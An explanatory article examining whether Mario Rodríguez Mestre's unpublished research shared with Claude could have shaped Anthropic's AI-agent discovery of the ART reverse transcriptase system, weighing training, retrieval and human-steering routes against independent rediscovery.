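# Did Mario Rodríguez Mestre's unpublished data shape Anthropic's ART enzyme finding?

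## The ART finding and the question Mestre raised

Array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, are a genetic system in certain viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced the system on 23 September 2026 and credited Claude with the discovery. According to the announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), a large group of agents (copies of Claude that each work through a task alone, using software tools) found ART in a database of genetic sequences "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, asked whether unpublished work he had shared with Claude had helped with the discovery.

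### Reverse transcriptases, jumbo phages and repeat arrays

Cells routinely copy DNA into RNA. A reverse transcriptase does the opposite, using a strand of RNA to build the matching DNA. David Baltimore and Howard Temin first found such enzymes in retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, and biologists have since found dozens more families across all domains of life. According to *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, reverse transcriptases probably began in mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves around a genome, and cells later put them to other uses. Human cells use one, telomerase, to rebuild the ends of chromosomes. Most of the bacterial ones studied so far help fight off viruses.

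Many bacterial reverse transcriptases remain unstudied. *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes* (Sharifi and Ye, 2021) describes a program that sorts these enzymes into classes and reports which genes surround each one. The surrounding genes matter because the enzymes often don't work alone. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the technical report behind Anthropic's announcement, notes that the same stretch of DNA often encodes a bacterial reverse transcriptase, a partner protein and RNAs that don't code for protein. In a retron, for example, the enzyme copies part of one of these RNAs into DNA. So a biologist who finds an unfamiliar reverse transcriptase will usually search the DNA around its gene for sequences encoding a partner protein and an RNA.

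ART comes from jumbo phages. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and jumbo phages are those with unusually large genomes, by convention more than 200,000 DNA letters. In a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, Basem Al-Shayeb described ten new groups of very large phages, some with genomes as big as those of the smallest bacteria. Genomes that size have room for much more than the genes a virus needs to copy itself, and much of it is still unexplored.

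A repeat array is a row of similar DNA units. Genomes are full of repeats, and many have no known function, so an array is not remarkable in itself. The famous exception is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system whose array stores snippets of DNA from past viruses between short repeats. The bacterium copies the array into short RNAs, each of which guides a cutting protein to the matching virus. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guide RNAs.

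It is also no longer the only exception. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes TIGR-Tas, a system that Feng Zhang's laboratory found mostly in phages and bacteria. Its regularly spaced repeats also encode guide RNAs. Molecular biologists therefore tend to look closely when they find an evenly spaced array beside the gene for a DNA-handling enzyme.

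### What ART consists of, and what the laboratory work showed

ART consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and an array of units that are each about 200 nucleotides long. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the arrays contain 3 to 21 units.

ART resembles CRISPR in its layout. In both, an array that could supply many different RNAs sits next to an enzyme that those RNAs might direct. But the differences are large. No ART array has the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays and encode the cutting proteins, and ART's units are several times longer than a CRISPR repeat. Anthropic argues that the likeness is worth taking seriously because only a handful of known systems combine these shared features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a reason to run experiments on ART, but not evidence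 that it does any of these things.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) noted that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had already identified the underlying reverse transcriptase. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the company claimed that Claude was apparently the first to notice the array and the partner protein. Outside help would therefore have to include more than the enzyme's existence, such as the fact that some of these enzymes sit beside a strange array.

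The main laboratory result is that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Anthropic's scientists, who did all the bench work themselves, also looked at data other researchers had published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. In those data, Constantin reports, the array's RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. That is a lot of RNA for DNA that encodes no protein, so the array is hard to dismiss as junk.

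Yoon and colleagues conclude that the data suggest a reverse transcriptase (RT) "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". Their data establish that the RNAs exist and are abundant during infection, but not that the enzyme binds them, copies them or responds to them in some other way. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) also quotes the team's statement that they "have not shown that the RT is active".

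Nobody knows what ART does for the phage, what the partner protein does, or whether any part of the system could edit a gene. Researchers still need to find what the short RNAs target, work out the partner protein's role, and learn how the phage regulates the whole system, according to 张 (2026) in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and show neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also careful not to assume ART would be useful, referring to its "biotechnological utility (if any)".

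### Mestre's question, and two others that get mixed up with it

Mestre is a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen who works on the same enzymes. He used Claude extensively while completing his doctorate there.

The dispute became public on 27 September, when the New York Times reported that Mestre's group had been studying these enzymes for years, had not yet published, and had shared unpublished material with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the material to train later models, which Anthropic denied. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and has said he cannot show that it did.

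Press coverage has tended to mix this question with two other arguments. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, has a headline about how independently Claude worked and a photo caption about Mestre's team sharing its research. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, moves within a few paragraphs from whether a repeating pattern counts as a discovery, to Mestre having already found it, to whether Anthropic learned from his conversations. These are separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others.

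Who saw ART first is a matter of scientific priority. By custom, most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first, so an unpublished draft counts for little. But a group can still use dated files to show that it knew something earlier, and Mestre may well be able to do so. That would show that his group found the system before Anthropic did, but not how Anthropic found it. Independent rediscovery is common in science, especially when groups search the same public databases.

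Accounts differ on how much of the work Claude did by itself. Anthropic announced that Claude made the discovery "autonomously", while Amodei wrote that it was "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The technical report describes a search that ran for about 21 hours without human intervention, followed by a phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that he thinks such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), a report for Smithsonian magazine, treats Claude's independence as what makes the work a major advance, given that nobody knows what ART is good for.

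Whether Claude worked autonomously is a separate question from whether it used borrowed information, however. Anthropic's biologists could have guided Claude throughout using only their own expertise, without any contribution from Mestre's drafts. Or a model could have picked up the idea from one of his drafts in training and then worked for 21 hours without human intervention. That run would have been autonomous in Anthropic's sense, even though the idea came from Mestre's draft.

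The question is whether Mestre's material reached Claude and, if it did, whether it affected the finding. A model can be trained on a document without retaining anything usable from it.

### How a language model comes to use a piece of information

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text. Whatever the model can later recall without help is stored in these weights. They mostly retain information that many documents repeat, but sometimes they also retain specific content from a particular document, which researchers call memorization.

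When a biologist gives Claude a draft chapter to edit, the model can use the chapter during that conversation, but its weights don't change. The company stores the user transcript, including uploaded files. For the chapter to influence a different user's Claude through training, the company would have to include that transcript, or something derived from it, in the training data of a later model, and that model would have to learn the relevant part well enough to use it. The ART agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, so the relevant training data is what went into that model before the search began.

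A model can also work from text that a person includes in its instructions or that it retrieves with tools, by opening a file, querying a database or searching the web. The ART agents did some retrieval. By Constantin's account, the agent that flagged ART checked the array against systems biologists already knew and looked for earlier papers on it before it reported the find. Mestre's material could have reached the agents this way only if it was somewhere they could open it during the run.

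Mestre's data could also have influenced the search through the people who decided what the agents should look for and read their results, even if the model never saw any of his work. Anthropic asked the agents to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. That left an enormous amount to search, but it directed the agents to one family of enzymes out of thousands. A scientist who had heard about odd arrays beside jumbo-phage reverse transcriptases could steer a search towards them by writing a brief like that, giving a hint, or picking one report out of many.

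These routes leave different evidence. If an agent opens a file or runs a search, its session log should show it. The log also records steering given as an instruction, but not a person's unstated reasons for choosing a topic. Training is the hardest to detect, because a model can use knowledge in its weights without looking anything up, and that knowledge may look like an ordinary observation. A session log with no sign of Mestre's data is therefore strong evidence against retrieval but only weak evidence against training.

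Claude may not have needed any of this. The array was in the DNA that the agents were reading, and a model that is good at spotting repeats could have found it without help from Copenhagen. The agent wrote in its notes that it saw the repeat pattern "by eye", but a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts could have written the same note.

### Public events, September to October 2026

- 23 September: Anthropic announces ART, together with its new life sciences group and laboratory, and releases the technical report. Anthropic revised the web page of the announcement on 7 October.
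- 27 September: The New York Times publishes Mestre's account and Anthropic's denial. The Irish Times reprints the story the next day.
- 8 October: CNN reports on the dispute, with comments from Mestre and from outside scientists. The same day, the website of a Texas television station carries Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.
- 11 October: The ART paper appears on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. Before the month is out, researchers at Google cite it in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026).

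## Mestre's case that his material may have reached Claude

Mestre says that his group had the system well before Anthropic did, and that he was using Claude for most of the time the group was working on it. He infers that some of the group's knowledge may have gone into a later model.

### The "jumbotron" work

Mestre came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He told the New York Times that the group had worked on the system and related molecules for four years, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. By his account, the team also knew about the repeats more than a year before the announcement, so by September 2025 at the latest. The team had published none of this by 16 October 2026, when the agency ran its own interview with him, *Claude'un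 "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*.

In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, an article for the Spanish news site elDiario.es, Martínez Ron (2026) reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022. He must mean an unpublished description, and it is unclear how much of the system he had by then, because he first came across the enzymes that year and the only date given for the repeats is 2025. The enzyme was already in the literature, so a 2022 draft that described only an odd enzyme in jumbo phages would have given Claude little that was new. A 2025 draft that described a long repeat array beside that enzyme would have contained much of what Anthropic later announced.

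Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that the two groups were looking at the same genes in the same viruses, and that the overlap went beyond similar families of proteins. Recul reports that he told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." If "the same genes" includes the partner gene, his team had all three parts of ART, but he did not go through the parts one by one in the Anadolu interview, so that remains a guess.

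### What he shared with Claude

For about three years, Mestre regularly used Anthropic's models in his research, for code and manuscripts. According to Recul's summary of his CNN interview, his private Claude account held dissertation drafts and his analyses of this system. He told Anadolu Ajansı that he had also discussed unpublished work with the model.

In the same interview he said he had installed extensions, which connect Claude to other services. Through them Claude could reach parts of his research environment, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the Google Drive that held the team's projects. The amount of shared material could therefore be much larger than a dissertation draft, which is one person's summary of the work. A shared drive might also hold sequence files and unfinished figures, and a team's chat might hold remarks by colleagues who never chose to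 show Claude anything.

Having access to a file doesn't mean Claude read it, though. An extension typically lets the model search for a file or message when a conversation calls for it, and anything the model doesn't fetch stays where it was stored. Mestre did not specify which files Claude opened, but one document describing the array would be enough for his argument.

The type of account, its training setting and the dates Mestre uploaded the drafts would help most, but neither Recul nor Anadolu Ajansı gives them. Anthropic's terms on training differ between consumer and commercial accounts, and "private" doesn't settle which kind he had. It suggests that he held the account himself rather than through the university, but it could also mean only that nobody else could see its contents.

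The upload dates matter just as much. During training, Mythos 5 could have learned the finding only from text Anthropic had already collected. There may well have been time for a description of the array to reach the training data if Mestre uploaded it in the autumn of 2025, but not if he first described the array to Claude a few weeks before the announcement.

### The argument, premise by premise

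Put in order, his statements make an argument with four premises:

1. Mestre's team had found the system before Anthropic's agents did.
2. Mestre gave the finding to Claude.
3. Anthropic can use conversations with Claude to train later models.
4. A later Claude model then reported the same finding.

Mestre has raised the possibility that the later model drew on his team's work. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he told the New York Times that he thought it was important to do so.

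For now, only Mestre's word supports the claim that his team found the system first. Recul points out that outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's evidence with Anthropic's, because his is unpublished. But his claim would be easy to check, since a doctorate produces dated drafts and analysis files, and colleagues on the project could contradict a false account. Mestre therefore probably didn't invent the claim, though he could have overstated it. People who have half-noticed something often remember it as clearer than it was once they see someone else's finished version.

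Mestre's account of what he gave Claude is also unverified, but both he and Anthropic should have records. He can look through any conversations he hasn't deleted, and Anthropic stores user transcripts. The most useful record would be a dated conversation that mentions the reverse transcriptase and the array together. Three years of regular use could easily include one, but he may have used Claude mostly to debug scripts and polish paragraphs about other enzymes, and those conversations wouldn't contain the finding.

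For a first suspicion, Mestre needs only to show that Anthropic was allowed to train on his conversations, and anyone can check this because Anthropic publishes the terms under which it may do so. The terms establish only what the company may do with a given kind of account. Finding out what it did with his would require its internal records. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user input.

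Only part of the last premise is public. Yoon and colleagues document that a recent model, Mythos 5, reported ART, but we again have only Mestre's word that ART is the same system as the jumbotrons. Biologists could test this precisely by comparing the sequences of his genes with those of ART to see whether they belong to the same family. They could then check his dated drafts for the array, the length of its units and the partner gene. The match is as close as he says if the drafts contain all three, but most of his argument fails if they contain only the enzyme, which was already public.

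Even if all four premises are true, Claude could have received the finding and a later Claude could have made it again independently. The argument therefore also depends on how closely the findings match, and a match is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that it would be unlikely otherwise. If an agent with no knowledge of Mestre's drafts would flag this array half the time, the match could at most double the odds that the agents had learned from the drafts, even if an agent that had learned from them was certain to flag it. If an uninformed agent would flag the array only once in a hundred searches, the match could raise the odds as much as a hundredfold.

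The numbers in Recul can support either view. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote up 20 of them. Finding Mestre's system among 200,000 enzymes looks like a remarkable coincidence, but the agents weren't choosing at random. They were looking for oddities, as a biologist would, and a long row of repeats beside an enzyme gene is odd. Writing up 20 systems also created 20 chances that a laboratory somewhere had unpublished work on one of them, so a different biologist might have come forward about a different system.

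Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that most of the genomic data underlying his work comes from public databases, so the agents could have found sequences like his without seeing anything he had written.

Mestre's case is still hard to dismiss, because he cannot check the most important step. He can find out what he shared, but only Anthropic can find out what Mythos 5 was trained on. He could not prove his suspicion even if it were correct, so his lack of proof counts for very little against him. It does not count in his favour either, since he would also lack proof if Claude had never learned anything from his thesis.

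### How his position changed from September to October

In September, according to Anadolu Ajansı, Mestre told the New York Times that people already knew of the system and that the real issue was whether Claude had reasoned its way to it or had been partly guided by his group's work. He was concerned that information from the research had gone into training later versions of Claude.

The word "partly" makes Mestre's suspicion easier to sustain. A faint association between jumbo-phage reverse transcriptases and repeats might have been enough to make an agent examine the neighbouring DNA more closely, without Claude reproducing a chapter of his dissertation. Such an influence would also be very difficult to rule out, because it might leave no recognizable wording behind.

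Other reports from the same days describe the suspicion differently. The headline of Martínez Ron's article says Mestre suspects that AI stole his ideas. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, says he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Read literally, that would mean people at the company had seen them, a suspicion that would need different evidence from one about training. The wording may just be loose, since it is a summary of a summary. The concern he raised with the New York Times was about the training of later models.

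He had also decided to stop all use of Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Media Monitor*. Martínez Ron quotes him as saying that he would leave it and that he recommended looking for alternatives. The decision makes sense even if he thought the suspicion was probably wrong, because a doctoral student who loses priority on a finding can't get it back, and other tools can edit a chapter.

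Mestre made a narrower claim in an interview CNN published on 8 October. According to Recul, he told CNN that he was not accusing anyone of deliberately taking his material and admitted that he had no proof. He thought the likelier explanation was that the search relied much more on human guidance and "prior scientific knowledge" than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest.

This is mostly a claim about autonomy. It could be true even if none of his files left his account, since Anthropic's biologists had plenty of knowledge themselves. It is also somewhat at odds with his original worry, because the more the company's experts and the published literature can explain, the less his drafts are needed as an explanation. The two claims are compatible only if "prior scientific knowledge" includes his own, and the phrase is broad enough that it might.

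Mestre still seemed worried in the Anadolu Ajansı interview eight days later. He said that Claude's result overlapped very closely with his team's and that their work might have steered Claude to it, but that he could not tell for certain whether Claude had used his unpublished research. He was less accusing than before, or at least more explicit about what he didn't know.

He was much firmer about the word "autonomous". He said that Anthropic had given the agents a narrow biological problem and that experts had computed the data set in advance. His description of the data fits the technical report, where Yoon and colleagues describe a survey of protein clusters. A cluster is a group of similar proteins, so someone has to compare and sort the sequences before anyone can survey the clusters. How much this takes away from Claude is debatable, because human biologists who search the same kind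 of database also start from other people's clusters and still get credit for what they notice.

Mestre added that he would call the process AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached its result without help from his work. He would therefore still object to how Claude's result was labeled even if Anthropic showed that none of his data reached Mythos 5.

Mestre spent the rest of the interview on what AI companies should change. He wants researchers to have clearer and more detailed control over their data, with open policies on how long companies keep it and explicit consent instead of ambiguous default settings. He also wants companies to separate the data a model handles while answering from the data it trains on, and to let users audit which connected services an agent can reach. He expects sensitive research to rely more on private systems that send no data outside and on open-source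 models that institutions run themselves.

Several of these demands are for information that his own case lacks. He could use a log of what the extensions had opened to check whether Claude ever read a file that described the array, and a record of which conversations a company had set aside for training to check whether that file could have been used for training. With both, he could have checked most of his suspicion himself before he took it to a newspaper.

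## Anthropic's denial and its account of what the agents were given

Anthropic replied to Mestre that it knows of no earlier published work describing ART, that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to those transcripts. These claims do not describe what information the agents had when they found ART. The main sources for that are the technical report and journalists' accounts based on it.

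### What each claim would rule out

If the claim about published work is true, Anthropic did not knowingly present a system from someone else's paper as new. But Mestre says his team had published nothing on the system, so the claim does not contradict the rest of his account. It is also weaker than what Anthropic had said days earlier. The company wrote in its announcement that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner protein (reproduced in Manney, 2026, *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*). If Mestre has files from 2025 that describe both, that statement is wrong, but the claim about published work could still be true.

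Only the claim about training answers what Mestre asked in September. If it means that no version of Claude was ever trained on any user's conversations, then his drafts could not have changed the weights of Mythos 5. The claim is probably not that broad, since Anthropic's *model training notice* lists some user conversations among its training sources, including those of users who opted in.

If the claim about access is true, the scientists who briefed the agents and read their reports had not looked up Mestre's conversations. They could still have heard about his work another way, such as from a talk or a colleague.

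The denial may also bear on training. In its announcement, Anthropic describes one team that both teaches Claude biology and runs the laboratory experiments. If the denial refers to that team, the people behind ART also help train Claude, and without access to user transcripts they could not have chosen Mestre's drafts as teaching material. The drafts could still have been in the general training data, which other people at the company presumably assemble.

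Outsiders can test the claim about published work by searching the literature. For the other two, they have to rely on Anthropic.

### The brief, the database and the harness

Biologists usually search large databases with a pipeline, a program that collects relatives of a known protein and sorts them by features its designers chose beforehand. It can find only the kinds of novelty they thought of. An expert reading the results may notice something else, but nobody can read billions of sequences. To address this, Yoon and colleagues used reverse transcriptases as a test case and asked whether language models could run such a search and also flag oddities that no one had written a rule for.

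The search began with one brief. Constantin says it asked for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, while 张 describes it as a request to find new reverse transcriptases worth attention in large-scale DNA data. The difference matters because an agent looking only for enzymes could stop at the enzyme's gene, but a request for systems gives it a reason to examine the surrounding DNA. Neither paraphrase mentions repeats or jumbo phages, and mentioning either would have given away a good part of the answer.

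The team ran the search on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude read files and write and run programs. Software called a harness assigned tasks to the agents and passed along their results. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. Many of an agent's instructions after the opening brief could therefore have come from other agents.

No person intervened for 21.5 hours. Constantin reports that in that time the agents ran 949 sessions and used 215.6 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The average session used about 227,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

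The token count is still tiny next to the database, which has about nine protein clusters for every token. The agents can't have read the database themselves, so they must have searched it with programs and read a small part of the results. Even the reverse transcriptases, of which the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters, were too many to study one by one. That leaves about 1,100 tokens per cluster, which also had to cover planning, coding and review. An ART array alone can run to more than 4,000 DNA letters. If the token count includes what the agents read, they probably looked closely at the DNA beside only a small share of these enzymes.

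So how an agent came to open this particular stretch of DNA matters at least as much as what it noticed there.

### From 200,000 enzymes to 19 reports

Press reports such as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) describe the search as narrowing in stages and round the numbers. Constantin, who worked from the technical report, gives 3,564 candidates and 19 written reports.

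She also describes the 3,564 as candidate partner families, meaning groups of proteins that might work with a reverse transcriptase. They are therefore not the 3,564 most promising of the 200,000 enzyme clusters. The agents scored possible partners because bacterial reverse transcriptases often have one. Following that known pattern could have led them to ART's partner gene without any outside hint.

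The array's discovery is harder to explain this way than that of ART's other two components. The enzyme was already in the literature, and the search was designed to find partners. The array doesn't encode a protein, so it can't appear in a protein database. An agent would come across it only after fetching the DNA around the enzyme's gene and reading past the protein-coding parts.

### What went into the run

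Yoon and colleagues' abstract and Constantin's and 张's descriptions of the run name most of the inputs in general terms. The right-hand column of this table lists details that would matter for Mestre's question but are missing from all three accounts.

| Input | What the accounts give | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Opening brief | One request for new reverse transcriptase systems | The exact wording, and any examples or hints |
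| Later tasks | Agents opened them during the run | The task that led to the ART session |
| Protein data | 1.9 billion clusters | The name and version of the database, and who did the clustering |
| DNA around the genes | An agent read it in raw form | Its source, and whether it came with labels |
| Known families | The agent compared ART with them | Which reference set it used, and who compiled it |
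| Literature | The agent searched it | The search tool, and whether it reached the open web |
| Software | Claude Code, with planning and reviewing agents | Standing instructions, and files the agents could open |
| Model | Claude Mythos 5 | What its training data contained |

Some of these gaps are probably harmless. The name of the protein database would help other biologists repeat the search, but such a database is unlikely to contain a doctoral student's notes on repeats. Any labels on the DNA matter more. Genome files often include annotations, and if a program had already marked the array as a repeat region, the agent would have needed much less insight to notice it.

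People who use Claude Code often keep standing instructions, a file of general advice that Claude reads at the start of every session. A biologist might sensibly write there that agents should inspect the non-coding DNA beside any unusual enzyme. Anthropic could fairly call this ordinary expert guidance high-level direction, but it would make the discovery of an array much less surprising and Mestre's drafts less necessary to explain it.

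The model is by far the largest input and the hardest to describe, because a company can list every file an agent opened but not everything the model learned before the run.

### The session that found ART

Yoon and colleagues list ART among the search's top candidates, but an agent found it by what Constantin calls a side path. The agent was reading raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase in a phage when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeat units, compared them with known families, searched the literature, and submitted the system as something new for people to review.

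The agent presumably meant that it had recognized the pattern directly from the sequence, without first running a program that looks for repeats. A person scrolling through the sequence could easily miss the repeats, because the units are about 200 letters long and only similar to one another. A language model is better placed to notice them because it can compare each passage with everything earlier in the text it has been given.

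The agent searched the literature after it had noticed the repeats, so the search cannot have prompted the observation. This is some evidence against retrieval, at least within this session.

The literature search is weaker evidence about what the agent already knew. An agent would run the same search if it had no idea that ART existed, if it had a vague sense that such enzymes sit beside repeats, or if its instructions required a check for novelty before filing a report.

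The agent in this session started with a task that another agent could have written. If an earlier agent had asked for a check on repeats near this enzyme, the idea would have begun elsewhere, and the remark about seeing the repeats "by eye" would describe only its last step. To rule that out, someone would have to trace the tasks from this session back to the opening brief and read the reviewing agent's comments along the way.

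Laboratory work has since supported the agent's judgment that the system was worth reporting. In Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), an employee of the biotechnology company Ginkgo writes that colleagues tested several of the predicted enzymes and found that they work as reverse transcriptases and are active on their own arrays. Anthropic's team had acknowledged in September that it had not yet shown that the enzyme was active. The test results don't help answer Mestre's question, because the enzymes would be just as active if the agent had learned about them from one of his drafts.

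### The signals inside Mythos 5

The words "by eye" are the model's own description of what it did, and such descriptions can be wrong, so Yoon and colleagues also examined the model's internals. They report attributing the agent's behaviour to specific signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

A model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list many times before it predicts what comes next. Some combinations of these numbers rise whenever the text has a particular property, and researchers can use them as signals for it. To look for a signal for repeated DNA, they can give the model sequences with and without repeats and see which combinations rise only when there are repeats.

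A match of this kind is only a correlation. The signal might rise whenever the model reads repeated DNA without affecting what the model writes about it. A better test is to suppress the signal and see whether the model stops remarking on the repeats. Yoon and colleagues make a causal claim when they write "attributable", so they need evidence from an intervention like this or from another way of tracing the signal's effect on the output.

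If the attribution holds, it counts against the simplest version of the training route, in which Mythos 5 sees the enzyme, recalls from one of Mestre's drafts that such enzymes have an array beside them, and reports one. A model doing that might make the same remark even if the DNA contained no repeats. If the agent's remark depended on signals that respond to repeats, the agent was using the DNA.

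The finding also makes it easier to believe that Claude did not need help to notice the array. Language models learn early in training to detect repetition, because when a passage starts to repeat, its first appearance is a very good guide to what comes next. A model trained on a lot of DNA has had plenty of practice at this, so the skill can be explained without an unpublished thesis.

But being able to see repeats is a general skill, and these signals presumably respond to many repeats that no biologist would care about. For the search to produce a report on ART, an agent had to open this stretch of DNA, notice the repeats and then decide that they were worth pursuing. The chance of the whole sequence is a product:

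*chance of a report = chance of opening the DNA × chance of noticing the repeats × chance of pursuing them*

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. The evidence from inside the model is about noticing, and it does little to explain why an agent opened this DNA or took these repeats seriously.

A faint memory of Mestre's drafts could have made a report much more likely while barely changing the agent's ability to see the repeats, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without the drafts, the search had a 10% chance of opening this stretch of DNA, a 90% chance of then noticing the repeats and a 50% chance of pursuing them. The chance of a report would be 4.5%. If the memory raised these chances to 30%, 95% and 90%, the chance of a report would be about 26%, nearly six times as high.

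The real numbers could be very different. If agents routinely looked at the DNA beside every unusual enzyme and followed up any long row of repeats, the drafts could have added almost nothing.

### What a prior hunch would look like in the transcripts

If an agent already knew about ART in detail, the order of events in the transcript would probably show it. The agent might say it was looking for an array when it asked for the DNA, run a repeat-finding program before reading any of the sequence, or state the length of the units before counting them. If it used the word "jumbotron", Mestre's private name for the enzymes, that alone would nearly settle the matter.

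The literature search could also provide evidence. If the agent had just noticed an odd array, it would probably search for combinations of general terms, such as reverse transcriptases and tandem repeats. A search for a property of ART that the agent had not yet observed would be suspicious. So would a search for Mestre's name, although Claude could know of him from his public work on these enzymes.

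The other sessions would help show whether this one was unusual. If agents opened the raw DNA beside hundreds of odd enzymes, the fact that one of them opened this stretch would need no special explanation. If they did so only a handful of times, including several in jumbo phages, it would be reasonable to ask why they looked there. It would also help to know how often agents saw repeats beside other enzymes and moved on. If others had ignored similar arrays, the agent that pursued this one might have had a reason it didn't write down.

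Researchers with access to Mythos 5's internals could check whether it learned to associate the enzyme with arrays in training, in the same way that Yoon and colleagues looked for the recognition of repeats. They could give the model only the enzyme's sequence, without any repeats, and see whether anything related to arrays becomes active. If so, the model learned the association in training. A negative result would be evidence against a strong association, though the researchers might have missed a weak one.

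The transcripts have the same problem, because models don't write down every influence on a choice and may not be able to. A transcript with none of these signs would be good evidence that the agent was not reciting a description of ART, but it could not rule out the partial guidance Mestre suspected.

Signs of prior knowledge would not necessarily point to Mestre's drafts either. Public sources on CRISPR explain that evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme can be important, and Mythos 5 had surely learned this from them. The agent's work would implicate the drafts only if it showed knowledge found nowhere else.

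### Releases and revisions since September

Most of these checks require the full transcripts, not just the session that found ART. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognized the repeats in the DNA, and Constantin quotes two words from one. It is unclear whether Anthropic has released all the transcripts, or the exact wording of the brief and the agents' standing instructions. An excerpt that begins with the agent noticing the repeats would omit how it got to that enzyme, which matters most here.

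Anthropic has revised its announcement at least twice, on 7 October and 28 October, and the post is now in the research section of its website. Anthropic kept the opening paragraph as it was on 23 September, including the statement that its scientists gave only high-level direction.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* cites the bioRxiv version of the technical report under its original title. That title still begins with "Autonomous AI agents", although the New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted in September had already reported Mestre's doubts about Claude's independence. But neither the title nor the opening of the announcement lists the inputs, so Anthropic could have changed its account of the prompt or the databases further down without changing either.

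## The case that public and shared knowledge explain the match

Mestre's team and Anthropic's agents could have found the same system independently. Both worked from public DNA data. Biologists had already published the enzyme and the search methods that lead from an enzyme to its neighbours, and some specialists say they already knew of the system. The people who set up Anthropic's search and read its reports were also experts. If this was enough to produce the finding, Mestre could be right that his team was first and that the two findings agree, even if his conversations with Claude played no part.

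### What biologists had already published

Anthropic conceded in its announcement, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the underlying reverse transcriptase "had been identified in previous studies". Neither Bot Mutiny nor Recul names those studies. "Identified" could mean that a biologist described the enzyme as a distinct family and remarked on the viruses that carry it. It could also mean that a program labelled the gene "reverse transcriptase" in a table of thousands that nobody read line by line. From such a label, an agent could have learned that the enzyme existed, but nothing about the DNA beside it.

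Mestre himself wrote some of the public background. In 2020, he and his colleagues published a survey of retrons, in which they found that a retron generally has three parts: a reverse transcriptase, an RNA that doesn't code for protein, and an additional protein. In 2022, they published a survey of a broader set of bacterial reverse transcriptases, many of them antiviral. They described 42 groups of these enzymes, most of which probably work with other genes, and found one of these systems in viruses from the human gut.

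These surveys presumably don't describe the array, since Mestre says his team has published nothing on the jumbotrons. But a model that had learned from them would have good reason to check the DNA around any unfamiliar reverse transcriptase, and ART is organized much like a retron. So Claude may have drawn on Mestre's work through public papers. The ART paper's reference list can't settle this, because a model can learn from a paper that its users never cite.

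Biologists call this method guilt by association. Genes that work together are often near each other in the genome, so the neighbours of an unknown gene are a clue to what it does. The method has a good record with antiviral genes. Biologists have used it to find 29 sets of them, and about a third of sequenced genomes of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled microbes) contain at least one of these sets.

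Specialists also had reasons to look for repeats. TIGR-Tas, from Feng Zhang's laboratory, has the layout closest to ART's, with guide-RNA repeats beside a protein gene. Anyone who knew of it and saw an array of repeats beside a phage enzyme would suspect guide RNAs, even if they had never heard of ART. But the proteins in TIGR-Tas are not reverse transcriptases.

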